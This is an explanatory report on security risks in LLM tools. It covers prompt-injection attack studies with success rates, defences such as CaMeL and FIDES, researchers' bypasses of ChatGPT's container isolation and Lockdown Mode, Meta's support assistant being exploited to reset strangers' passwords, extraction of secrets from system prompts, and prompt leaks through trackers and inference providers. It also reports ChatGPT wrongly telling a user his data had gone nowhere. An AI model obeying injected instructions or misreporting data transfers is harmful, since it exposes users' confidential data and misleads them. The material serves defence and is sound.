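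| Model under attack | Weaker attacker (Gemini 3.8 Flash), 150 tries | Strongest attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 tries | Strongest attacker, 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

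The last three are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They do well on ordinary tests of ability but had almost no resistance here. Argon did far better, though its attacker still succeeded in 13% of the scenarios after 150 tries and 34% after 320. At a constant rate of success, the second figure would have been about 26%. The attacking agents may have been learning as they went, although with only 100 scenarios some of the difference could be chance.

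Many models that would record a blood-pressure reading would refuse to send out a password, and a finished product has further defences, so criminals could not necessarily steal data from a third of the tools that run on Argon. The harmless goals are still relevant to real attacks, because a reminder with false bank details for a supplier looks harmless too. Kurakin and colleagues point out that an attacker can combine several innocent-looking steps to cause harm.

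In one smaller test with Google's outer defences switched on, a weaker version of the attacker broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 standard scenarios within 25 tries. The attacker, the scenarios and the number of tries all differed from the main test, so the result doesn't show how much the outer defences helped.

### What developers report about their newest models

Anthropic's system cards show a similar improvement. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. It also found Sonnet 5 more robust than Sonnet 4.6. Opus 5 then improved on Mythos 5. The Decoder reported that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios used to test browser agents.

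If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the situations the agent meets, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An attacker will also look for situations unlike those in the test. Anthropic has released newer models since then, including Mythos 5.2, whose system card has its own section on injection (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

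The results in the cards also depend heavily on the setting. The attack that succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of cases on a graphical interface never worked in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. Safeguards around the model lowered the success rate on the graphical interface from 78.6% to 57.1%. Improved safeguards made a proportionally larger difference in Anthropic's own tests of Opus 4.5 as a browser agent. An adaptive attacker succeeded in 8.0% of attacks on the model alone, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with the improved ones. The failure of the filters in the study by Nasr and colleagues is therefore poor evidence that every outer defence is useless.

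### Whether models are becoming safe enough

OpenAI is optimistic that models will become harder to attack, because each better model can serve as a better attacker in training the next. The developer can also find weaknesses in private and fix them before release, and OpenAI does not give the public access to GPT-Red. Successful attacks have declined from one generation to the next, which fits this argument.

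Kurakin and colleagues are less confident because better models also help attackers. Across the seven models in their study, resistance within 150 tries averaged 42% against the weakest Gemini attacker and 23% against Argon. Attackers' skill at injection also seemed to correlate roughly with their skill at finding and exploiting ordinary software flaws, although the study compared only five attackers. Argon was not specially trained to attack, so others could build a similar attacker with any comparably capable model if they could get it to carry out the attacks.

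Their results also give the optimists some support. When each Gemini model attacked another copy of itself, resistance within 150 tries was 17% for 3.6 Flash, 82% for 3.7 Flash, 73% for 3.8 Flash and 87% for Argon. This suggests that defence has at least kept up with attack when both models are from the same generation, though four models from one company are too few to settle the matter. But an attacker can choose the newest model while the accounting firm's supplier still uses last year's or a cheap open-weight one. In the same study, 3.8 Flash's resistance fell from 73% against itself to 34% against Argon.

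The best current models will probably ignore a clumsy instruction in a newsletter, and that may be enough for an assistant that only summarises newsletters. This resistance is a weak basis for letting an agent read strangers' email and pay invoices without asking anyone, since an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once. Both Dziemian and colleagues and Kurakin and colleagues recommend adding defences outside the model, such as limits on what an agent can do after an injection succeeds.

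## Limiting what a deceived tool can do

An injection can do harm when the orchestrator acts on the model's output. Developers can therefore give the orchestrator and the systems around it rules that still apply after an attacker has fooled the model.

### Giving the tool less access

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its current task needs. An assistant that summarises email needs to read the mailbox, but not to send mail or open web pages. If the accounting firm withholds those abilities, an attacker who deceives the assistant can't use them.

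In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tested a defence called Tool Filter, in which the model picks the tools it needs at the start of a task and loses access to the rest. They used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planted injections. An agent running on GPT-4o carried out the attacker's task 152 times without protection and 20 times with Tool Filter. Half of those 20 were in banking, probably because a user who wants to pay a bill and an attacker who wants money both need the payment tool.

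OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page for a restricted setting in ChatGPT, ranks permissions by risk for administrators. Reading through a trusted app is less likely to leak data, although it can supply the data an attacker wants. Writing is riskier, and OpenAI advises against any write action whose effects an attacker might see. By that test, adding a note to a private calendar is safer than adding the same note to a meeting with an outside guest.

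Least privilege cannot remove a dangerous combination of permissions when the job requires it. For example, a firm that buys an agent to answer clients has to let it read their mail and send replies. The remaining option is to control how the agent uses the two permissions together.

### Fixing the plan before reading the mail

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, by Debenedetti and colleagues, describes CaMeL, a design that limits what a deceived tool can do by separating the model that makes decisions from the text that could corrupt them. CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use one model to plan and another to read. Suppose an employee types "Summarise Mr Okafor's latest email and send the summary to my manager."

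1. The planning model receives her request and a list of tools, but no mail. It writes a plan to fetch the email, have it summarised and send the result to the manager.
2. An ordinary program carries out the plan. It fetches the email and stores it under a name such as `email_1`. The planning model can use that name but never sees the text.
3. The second model, which has no tools, reads the email and writes a summary. The program stores this too.
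4. The program attaches labels to every stored item, recording who may read it and whether it came from a trusted source. The summary inherits the email's labels.
5. Before sending anything, the program compares the labels with the firm's policy. If the action breaks the policy, the program blocks it or asks the employee.

A hidden instruction in the email reaches only the second model. It can corrupt the summary, but it can't add a step to the plan. Adaptive attacks beat filters and trained models by rephrasing an injection hundreds of times, but this doesn't help against the check in step 5, which depends on labels rather than wording.

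The guarantee holds only if the labels and the policy are right. If an administrator marks a shared folder as trusted and clients can upload files to it, an attacker's text in those files will be labeled as trusted. The guarantee also depends on the tools themselves being trustworthy.

This protection makes CaMeL less flexible. Its plan cannot depend on what the tools return, as Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. An employee can't ask the assistant to work through a to-do list, because the planning model would have to read the list to know what to do. The effect varies with the type of work. Costa and colleagues found that the right actions depended on the data in 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks, but in 44% of its banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks. According to Kolluri and colleagues, CaMeL and similar designs complete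 up to 30% fewer tasks on AgentDojo.

### A rule for outgoing email

Suppose the accounting firm lets the assistant send an email only if every recipient is allowed to read the content and no recipient's address came from untrusted text. Mail from outside the firm counts as untrusted, and what the employee types counts as trusted.

When the assistant combines two items, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. If the employee, her manager and Mr Okafor may read his tax return, and only the employee and her manager may read an internal memo, then a text based on both has these permitted readers:

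{employee, manager, Okafor} ∩ {employee, manager} = {employee, manager}

The text also becomes untrusted if either source was untrusted. The program can therefore apply the rule without interpreting the email. The table shows how the rule applies to three emails, assuming the firm lets managers read all staff mail.

| What the assistant tries to send | May the recipient read it? | Source of the address | Result |
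|---|---|---|---|
| Mr Okafor's tax return to an attacker, as hidden text in a stranger's email demands | No | Untrusted email | Blocked |
| Mr Okafor's tax return to the manager, after the employee said "send it to whoever he names in his email" | Yes | Untrusted email | Blocked |
| A summary of the day's mail to the manager, with a supplier's false bank details in it | Yes | Employee's request | Sent |

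The first email is the kind of theft the rule is meant to stop, and it fails both conditions. The second is harmless and the employee wanted it sent, but the program blocks it too because it can't tell an address that a client gave in good faith from one that an attacker planted. She can still send it by typing the manager's address herself.

The third email could cost the firm a lot of money, because the assistant sends what the employee asked for to the person she named, and the manager then pays the wrong account. Costa and colleagues acknowledge this gap, giving the example of an email that makes the reading model produce an empty summary. A stricter policy could require the content to be trusted too, but then the assistant could never send anyone a summary of outside mail.

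A firm could also loosen the rule. In the version that Kolluri and colleagues use, the agent may send data if the recipients are allowed to read it or if the agent decided to send it before any untrusted text could influence that decision. An employee could then have the agent send a confidential draft to a new auditor who isn't yet on the list of readers. The reasoning is that a disclosure is probably intentional if no untrusted text could have prompted it.

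### What FIDES gains and loses

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the labels and checks but lets the plan change during the task. The planning model receives trusted results directly, and the software hides only results that would make the model's context window less trusted. The model can open a hidden result if the task requires it, but the software then treats everything in the window as untrusted and blocks most actions with consequences.

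The planning model can also have the second model answer a question about a hidden text in a fixed format, such as yes or no. Deciding whether an email asks for a meeting, for example, takes only one bit. An attacker can make the answer wrong but can't fit an instruction into it. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks didn't need it.

The table gives their results with GPT-4o. The last four columns show the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

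| Agent | Successful injections | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Basic, with policy checks | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, without policy checks | 21 | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

The policy checks account for the zeros. FIDES lets the agent complete more tasks under those checks, but its simple average across the four columns is still only 50%, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. A better planning model recovers some of the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, because o1 was better at working with text it couldn't see. Both models are now old, so a current one might well do better still.

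The zeros depend partly on how Costa and colleagues defined untrusted data and successful attacks. They marked as untrusted every type of field that the benchmark's attacks use, but a firm facing unknown attackers can't know so exactly which fields to mark. AgentDojo's scoring also counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks. Costa and colleagues reviewed such cases by hand and excluded those where the software had blocked the action, where the policy allowed it, or where the attack had only altered some text. The last group includes harms like the false bank details.

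Some of the tasks are lost unnecessarily. Software can't easily tell which inputs a model used, so it gives the output the strictest label among them, and the labels spread. In *Sightline*, Xu and colleagues use the model's internal attention to estimate which inputs the output drew on. In a test with an agent, their method removed about half of the unnecessary labels and let no attack through. But they calibrate it to miss about 1% of the real connections, and that figure assumes that future inputs resemble the ones used for calibration, while an attacker would look for text that doesn't. The method therefore gives up some of the certainty that makes labels attractive.

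### Asking a person

Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons make labels look worse than they are. The tests count a task as failed if the policy blocks a necessary step, yet they let the unprotected agent take any action. Few companies would run an agent that way. For example, GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, can read files without asking in Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor, but it needs the user's approval for other actions. Labels could let such a tool skip the approval request whenever an action clearly complies with the policy.

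The weakness of approval is that people stop reading what they approve. If an employee sees thirty requests each working day and one in a thousand is malicious, she will see a malicious one about every seven weeks. Costa and colleagues cite this "confirmation fatigue" as a known drawback, though they did not measure it. They also warn that an attacker can write a request to look reasonable.

Kolluri and colleagues measured how often an agent has to ask a person for approval. On AgentDojo, basic labels cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks. Their own agent, Prudentia, knows the policy and plans around it, and it needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES. On WASP, a second benchmark, it needed none. But they assumed that a person would approve every request in a task that ended well, so the results don't show whether people pay more attention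 when they get fewer requests.

Prudentia reduces interruptions partly by letting the agent ask whether an employee vouches for a whole text, such as an email, instead of requesting approval for each task in it. If the employee says yes, the agent treats the text as trusted. For an email containing ten chores, one question is much less annoying than ten, but it is also a much bigger decision, because if the email hides an eleventh instruction, vouching for the email switches off the protection against that instruction too. For a payment, a separate question that shows the amount and account number seems worth the interruption.

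### Checking what comes out

A developer can also use ordinary code to check the model's output before anyone receives it. Deep, Emmons and colleagues reported in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026) that only this kind of defence withstood their tests. They put three secrets, including a login token, into a system prompt and built an automated attacker to try to extract them. The attacker sent ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds and revised them according to the replies.

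Screening the incoming messages failed at round 39, and adding rules such as never to reveal credentials failed at round 49. Of the single defences that failed, the one that lasted longest repeated the security rules before and after the rest of the prompt, and it held until round 277. Most of these defences had looked strong after 25 rounds. Nothing leaked when the output filter, which blocked any reply containing pieces of the system prompt, was used alone or when all the defences were combined. Deep and colleagues report a total of 15,000 attacks, but the six runs of 5,000 they describe would make 30,000.

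This is a good result for a narrow job. The filter had the exact text to look for, and the experiment tested only attacks typed directly by a user, not indirect injection. More importantly, the researchers also detected leaks by looking for exact matches, so a reply that encoded a password or paraphrased the model's instructions could have passed the filter and still counted as safe. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells AI security testing, and they recommend keeping sensitive AI systems away from the public until "tools like Swept AI" have verified the defences.

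For the accounting firm, such a filter could protect a password but not much else. A summary of client mail is supposed to contain confidential figures, so a filter that removed them all would make the assistant useless. The password is safer if the orchestrator holds it and logs in for the model, as Deep and colleagues also recommend, because the model then has no password to reveal.

### Gaps in ChatGPT's isolation

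Agents often write and run code. This code could do serious damage on a computer that holds anything valuable, so developers run it in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and little or no network access. ChatGPT uses containers to analyse data, and OpenAI designed them so that code inside could not contact the internet directly.

Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes how data could leak from ChatGPT. OpenAI had blocked ordinary outbound connections, but the security company's researchers found that they could send data out through a background service that looks up internet addresses. A user could trigger the leak by pasting in a prompt advertised as a productivity trick, or by opening a customised version of ChatGPT that an attacker had built.

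In one demonstration, a user gave a "personal doctor" his laboratory results, and the attacker's server received his name and the model's medical assessment. ChatGPT normally asks before it sends data to an outside service, but neither the model nor the software around it treated the lookups that carried the data as a transfer, so even an attentive user would have had no request to refuse. When asked, ChatGPT replied that the data had not gone anywhere. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem and finished deploying a fix on February 20, 2026.

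Check Point later found a route between different customers' containers. The containers could not communicate directly, but they could all reach an internal service for installing software, according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*. Code in one container could leave a note on that service, and code in another customer's container could read it. The attacker still had to get a prompt or a shared conversation to the victim. In the demonstration, ChatGPT then fetched email from the victim's connected Gmail account and passed it to the attacker's session while answering an ordinary question. OpenAI has since closed this route as well.

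OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode in February 2026 for people who can't accept such risks. It limits web browsing to stored copies of pages and turns off agent mode, deep research and file downloads. Injections can still reach the model, but they should not be able to send data out. At launch, OpenAI described this as "deterministically preventing" outbound requests, in a passage quoted in Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

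Check Point got around ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode through a feature that had little to do with AI. ChatGPT can show a preview of a web page it has written, and OpenAI had restricted these previews to stop them from contacting other sites without the user's consent. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), a new window opened from inside a preview could escape those limits. In the desktop program, data could leave without the user clicking anything. OpenAI fixed the flaw on September 18, 2026. It now says on its help page that Lockdown Mode "does not guarantee" that data can't get out, and lists unforeseen combinations of features among the remaining risks.

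A deterministic rule gives the same result every time, but it covers only the routes where someone has installed it. OpenAI's developers had to think of the address lookups, the software installer and the preview window, while Check Point needed to find only one they had missed. Still, OpenAI could close each gap for all its customers at once, as Microsoft had done with EchoLeak. Check Point was also demonstrating the flaws rather than stealing anything.

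### The Instagram takeovers

Meta's AI support assistant helps users who can't get into their accounts. Attackers exploited a missing check that let it send a password reset link to an email address that had never belonged to the account. On the last weekend of May 2026, pro-Iranian images appeared on the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and a senior member of the US Space Force. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that instructions for getting the assistant to reset other people's passwords were circulating on Telegram.

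Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a June 5 letter to Nebraska's attorney general, attributes the incident to a bug "in a separate code path", which failed to compare the address with the one on file. Meta maintains that the AI tool "functioned as intended". That may be true of the model, but account owners were relying on the whole tool. A more cautious model would probably not have helped much, because locked-out users also ask for reset links. The comparison belonged in ordinary code, where it would have worked regardless of what anyone typed to the assistant.

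The breach began on April 17 and Meta discovered it on May 31, according to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), which put the number of people affected at 20,225. The true number may be lower, since Meta told Nebraska that its count for that state could include owners who had reset their own passwords. Meta switched the assistant off the day it discovered the breach and cancelled the outstanding links. Even with a new password, attackers could not log in to accounts with two-factor authentication turned on, because Instagram required a second proof of identity that the assistant could not reset.

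## Leaks through storage, accounts, trackers and vendors

Companies store, forward and log prompts like any other text, and an outsider might gain access to any copy. Many leaks from LLM tools happen this way, without anyone tricking the model.

Suppose an employee of the accounting firm pastes a client's letter into a chat app instead of the office assistant. The app saves the conversation in a database so that she can find it again. If she uses the app's website, tracking scripts from other companies may run on the page. If the app's developer doesn't run its own model, it may send the prompt to an intermediary, which passes it to an inference provider, a company that runs models for others. The provider may log the prompt or keep it as a test sample, and backups then copy the databases and logs. By the time she reads the answer, the letter may be in half a dozen places, and she has probably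 heard of only one of the companies involved.

### Databases left open

Many apps connect directly to a database run by a cloud company. Anyone who takes the app apart can find the database's address, so the safety of the stored conversations depends on the access rules, which should let each user read only their own records. If the developer sets the rules to let everyone read, a stranger can download all the conversations without stealing a password.

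*302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October 2026 that a leak at 302.ai, a platform that sells access to many AI models, had exposed 17.6 million files, including private chats and business documents. After a leak like this, it can be hard to tell whether a stranger took anything, because downloads from open storage can look like normal use.

Small chat apps may have the same problem, but the best-known figure about them is misleading. Intelligibberish's *99% of AI Chat Apps Are Leaking Your Data* (2026) cites a finding that 196 of 198 iPhone AI apps exposed user data, and treats it as a failure rate. The figure appears to come from Firehound, a public catalogue by the security group CovertLabs. AppleInsider's *Highly insecure AI apps in the App Store are leaking* describes Firehound as a catalogue of data that apps have leaked, with 198 apps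 on it. The figure can't show how common leaks are because it comes from a list of apps chosen for leaking data.

Intelligibberish also reports that a security researcher called Harry scanned 200 iPhone AI apps and found that 103 had databases anyone could read. That rate, about half, is more believable, although it depends on how he chose the apps.

### What chatbot websites send to trackers

A tracker is a script from an advertising or analytics company that a website's owner adds to its pages. It typically sends the company the address and title of the page a visitor is on. On a chatbot's website, the address identifies one conversation and the title often describes its topic. If the chatbot lets anyone with the address open the conversation, the company can read it too.

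LeakyLM, a May 2026 study by researchers at the Madrid research institute IMDEA Networks, examined four assistants under different account types and cookie choices.

| Assistant | Sent regardless of cookie choice | Sent only if the user accepted optional cookies | Who can open a chat's address by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Chat address and topic to Google Analytics, for logged-in users of the free version | No other trackers seen | Only its owner |
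| Claude | Name, email address and chat address to Intercom, a customer-support service | Cookie identifier and browser details to Meta; chat address to Datadog, a monitoring service; email and chat address to as many as eleven advertising and marketing services | Only its owner |
| Grok | Chat address and topic to Google | Chat address and topic to Meta and TikTok; scrambled email address to TikTok | Anyone |
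| Perplexity | Email address and chat address to Datadog; scrambled email address to Singular, a marketing service | None listed | Anyone, for chats without an account; otherwise only its owner |

The web address of a Perplexity chat contains roughly the first thirty characters of the user's first question. If a user began with "can my client hide income from", Datadog could read those words in the address alone. Perplexity also sent chat addresses to Meta until April 3, 2026, three days after a US class action was filed. The researchers think the lawsuit may be why it stopped.

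The researchers found no evidence that any tracker's owner had read a conversation. Having the address of an ordinary private chat on ChatGPT or Claude shouldn't be enough to read it, because the address opens only for the user who owns the chat. Besides Perplexity's thirty characters, the researchers list only one case of a tracker receiving the wording of messages. When a user shared a Grok chat and had accepted optional cookies, TikTok's tracker could collect message text and the address of a screenshot.

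The finding about Claude and the eleven services is less direct than the others because it comes from a configuration file. The data would travel between companies' servers, where neither the researchers nor a user's ad blocker can detect it. The same configuration excludes conversation titles from that data.

The researchers told xAI, which makes Grok, about their findings but had received no reply at the time of writing. Their timeline lists no reply from the other three companies. They left out Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI because Google, Microsoft and Meta run their own trackers, so those assistants may be no better.

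### Intermediaries and stolen prompts

OpenRouter gives developers access to hundreds of models through one connection. It forwards each request to an inference provider, and every company on the route can read the whole prompt. Developers can mark a request "zero data retention", which means the provider should not routinely store it after answering.

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) tested whether prompts stay private on such routes. HD Moore, chief research officer at the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, and his team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. Each prompt contained a web link and login keys that appeared nowhere else, a kind of bait that security researchers call a canary. The keys belonged to empty accounts at AWS, Amazon's cloud service, which recorded every attempt to use them. Anyone who tried a key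 must have seen the prompt that contained it, so the team could trace the leak to a particular model, route and privacy setting.

KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* describes how the team also mapped the routes. Each request included the address of an image on a Dragos server, and any system that fetched the image revealed its location. The team also sent slightly faulty requests, and each intermediary added its own layer to the resulting error messages. Of about 2,000 routes, several hundred included a system that Dragos couldn't identify.

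Thieves were stealing prompts from three inference providers, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that the earliest breach began in mid-July. In the largest, the thief took every request the researchers sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. Those requests contained a couple of hundred keys, and the thief tried some of them within hours. Dragos thinks the thief almost certainly copied real customers' prompts too.

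Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the thief was copying traffic as it arrived. If so, a retention setting could not have protected that traffic, because the provider had not yet decided what to store. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests were marked for zero retention.

Other prompts leaked without a break-in. On one online marketplace, individuals offered to run models at the lowest price, switched on logging and read what customers sent. A person in France took passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand. One intermediary forwarded some of its traffic to this marketplace without telling its customers.

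A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos did not name, opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked zero retention or "no data collection". Somebody posted one link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after the researchers sent the prompt, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes.

*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) describes a possibly related explanation from the Chinese company MiniMax, which said its security software had extracted links from some requests, logged them and automatically opened some, even when the requests were marked zero retention. MiniMax has disabled this on the routes it has confirmed and deleted the stored links. It found no sign that prompt text had reached anyone else. MiniMax may not be the lab Dragos meant, and automatic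 scanning would not explain how a link ended up in a chat.

OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (its term for a provider's connections to particular models). Some of the withdrawals were precautionary. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. The company is adapting the canary method to run its own checks.

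Dragos sells security products and has not named the providers, but the actions of OpenRouter and MiniMax support important parts of its account. The study is stronger evidence that leaks happen than of how common they are. A thief who reads a prompt and ignores the key leaves no trace, so Dragos could have missed many leaks. Its sample was also not representative of real traffic.

### Providers and the copies they keep

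A company can be careful with its customers' chats and still have them exposed through a supplier. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, November 2026) reported that a second security incident at the inference provider Fireworks AI had exposed some conversations with Notion's AI assistant. Notion is a popular program for notes and documents, and many of its users had probably never heard of Fireworks.

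Copies made for testing can leak long after a provider has answered the prompt. Together AI, another inference provider, told customers in *Security event* that some prompts from June and July 2026 had leaked. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company had kept samples of customers' prompts in a private store for software testing, and that one of its coding agents put a credential for that store into public code. An intruder used the credential to download the samples, which included five decoy credentials from security researchers. Backups create the same risk, since a credential that opens one may give an intruder months of old conversations.

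### When retrieval ignores permissions

An LLM tool can also leak information to the wrong person inside a company. The accounting firm's shared drive checks permissions when an employee opens a file, but those permissions don't automatically carry over to the retrieval index. *Data Leakage*, an article by the security company CrowdStrike, warns that the model can't enforce document permissions that are lost in indexing.

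Suppose the software company builds the firm's index using an administrator's account, which can open every file. The indexing program stores the text of each passage but not the list of people allowed to read it. An employee preparing for her annual review asks, "What do senior accountants here earn?" The retriever passes the two closest matches to the model.

| Passage | Score | Who may open the file |
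|---|---|---|
| Salary file: "Daniel Reyes, senior accountant, €64,000" | 0.91 | Partners and personnel staff |
| Staff handbook: "Partners review salaries every April" | 0.80 | All staff |
| Old job advert: "Senior accountant, pay depends on experience" | 0.77 | All staff |

The salary file comes first because it best answers the question. The assistant tells her what Mr Reyes earns, even though her question was innocent and the model used only the text it received.

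The remedy is to store the list of permitted readers with each passage and have the search program discard anything she can't open before it ranks the rest. She would then get the handbook and the job advert. Telling the model not to discuss salaries would be a poor substitute, since the model may not follow the instruction.

The filter works only if its permissions are up to date. If the firm restricts the salary file on Monday morning but the index updates its permissions overnight, the file stays searchable all day. Text based on the file can also expose its contents. A partner could legitimately ask the question and save the answer in a folder open to all staff, where the assistant would find it for anyone.

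### Secrets in the system prompt

Some developers put passwords in the system prompt and tell the model to keep them secret. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, warns that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret".

Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, tested how well models protect secrets in their system prompts. Their November study, Nevan, covered 363 models from OpenRouter's catalogue. Each model's system prompt contained a random sixteen-character code and an instruction never to reveal it, even in a poem, a riddle or a translation. An AI agent, guided by a human researcher, then tried to get the model to reveal the code. An attack counted as successful only if the exact code appeared in a reply.

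The attacks succeeded against 296 of the 363 models, or 82%. Of the other 67, 50 were still pending and the researchers had discarded 17. The attacks also extracted the code from four models released later. In 170 of the 300 successful attacks, the agent used a language other than English, most often French.

A model counted as leaking if it revealed the code once, so 82% is not the chance that a particular request will work. The catalogue also includes cheap models and models tuned for role-play, which may leak more easily than those behind major products. Models might also protect a real bank password differently from a meaningless code. But a single successful request is enough to expose a developer's password. Serpa and colleagues recommend keeping secrets out of system prompts and enforcing critical rules outside the model. They also point to public collections of system prompts that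 strangers have extracted from more than thirty AI products, including the coding tools Cursor and Replit.

### What staff paste into public tools

Employees can leak confidential data themselves. SC Media's *Leaky chatbots* reports that Samsung employees leaked semiconductor source files when they used ChatGPT to debug code. Samsung banned internal use of ChatGPT in 2023, according to LeakyLM.

Reliable leak rates are harder to find than anecdotes. ThreatCluster's *AI Data Leaks Expose Sensitive Information Across Major Platforms* (2026) cites research by Cyberhaven that 39.7% of AI interactions expose sensitive data. Cyberhaven sells software to prevent such leaks, so it benefits from a high figure. The figure also depends on what Cyberhaven counts as sensitive and as exposed. Pasting a client's letter into a tool the firm has approved for that use is very different from pasting it into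 a free app.

LeakyLM cites a finding by Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, that 15.1% of people in the EU aged 16 to 74 used generative AI for work in 2025. That gives an idea of how many people could make this mistake, though many of them may never have entered anything confidential.

Data can also leak without anyone pasting it into a tool. ThreatCluster reports that Grok Build, xAI's coding agent, uploaded developers' entire code repositories, including passwords, to cloud storage.

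Some governments have set rules for their own staff. Since October 2023, guidelines from Taiwan's Executive Yuan, its executive branch, have barred officials from giving generative AI confidential or personal information. But the guidelines allow some use of closed models on the government's own premises, depending on how the information is classified. Hong Kong told government staff in a July 2026 guide not to enter classified or personal data into public AI platforms. Taiwan's approach seems more practical than a complete ban, because employees with a safe tool for the job have less reason to use an unsafe one.

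### How far the usual remedies go

Access control is often the cheapest remedy. Correct access rules would have kept unauthorized users out of the iPhone apps' databases and the salary file. They do less against an intruder with a valid credential, like the one who got into Together AI's private store.

Encryption protects a prompt while it travels and makes the data on a stolen disk unreadable without the key. But the model normally needs readable text, so the provider has to decrypt the prompt, and an attacker inside the provider's systems can copy it once it is decrypted. Some providers offer confidential computing, which uses special hardware to isolate the memory where the model runs from the rest of the machine.

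NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes a limit of this method. An intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, the program NEAR AI used to run models, and on November 8 could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. Isolated memory offers little protection when the flaw is in the program that has to read the prompts.

Short retention leaves a later intruder with less to steal, but it can't stop someone who copies prompts as they arrive. It depends on every company along the route keeping its promise to delete data, and customers often have to ask for it. For example, OpenRouter's default allows providers that may store data, and switching off training in the account settings excludes only providers that train on prompts.

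Deletion works only on the copies a company can find and control. When a user deletes a chat, it may remain in older backups and in the records of a tracker or an inference provider. If Grok users restrict access to a chat they have already shared, its link keeps working until they revoke it. Text is even harder to remove once a developer has trained a model on it. Users may not know about a leak, since notification depends partly on the law, and OpenRouter noted that some affected providers had made no public statement.

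A firm can avoid outside providers by running an open model on its own computer. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list costs $6,950, and Dragos thinks that for most teams, running a model this way makes sense only for their most sensitive work. The firm is then responsible for securing the machine. Paganini (2026) reported in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* that researchers at Mysterium VPN, a privacy software company, found 36,769 AI endpoints exposed on the internet. Only 2% had the kind of login check the researchers looked for, although an exposed endpoint does not necessarily hold private data.

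The remaining option is to send less data. After the MiniMax incident, Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told users of three of those models to treat any password or key in their prompts as exposed and to revoke any that had leaked. A firm can't replace a client's tax history the way it can replace a password in minutes, so an employee who wants help wording a letter should remove the name and figures first.

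## Risks in training data and third-party components

Some risks in an LLM tool exist before anyone uses it. The model may have learned private details from its training text, or a hidden behaviour that an outsider planted in it. The tool also includes model files, software packages and connectors from people the accounting firm has never heard of, and any of these components could contain an attacker's code or instructions.

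### When a passage counts as extractable

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the training text more probable. The model mostly learns general patterns, but it sometimes learns a particular passage well enough to repeat it, which researchers call memorisation. They call it extraction when someone recovers the passage by prompting the model.

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test for extraction. A researcher gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage known to be in its training data. If the model continues with exactly the other 50, the passage counts as extracted.

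A model may reproduce a short piece of its training text only because the text was easy to guess. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested the open model OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training data ended. When ten tokens were missing, the model correctly completed 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the passages it could not have seen, so predictability could account for about a quarter of the apparent extractions. With 50 missing tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

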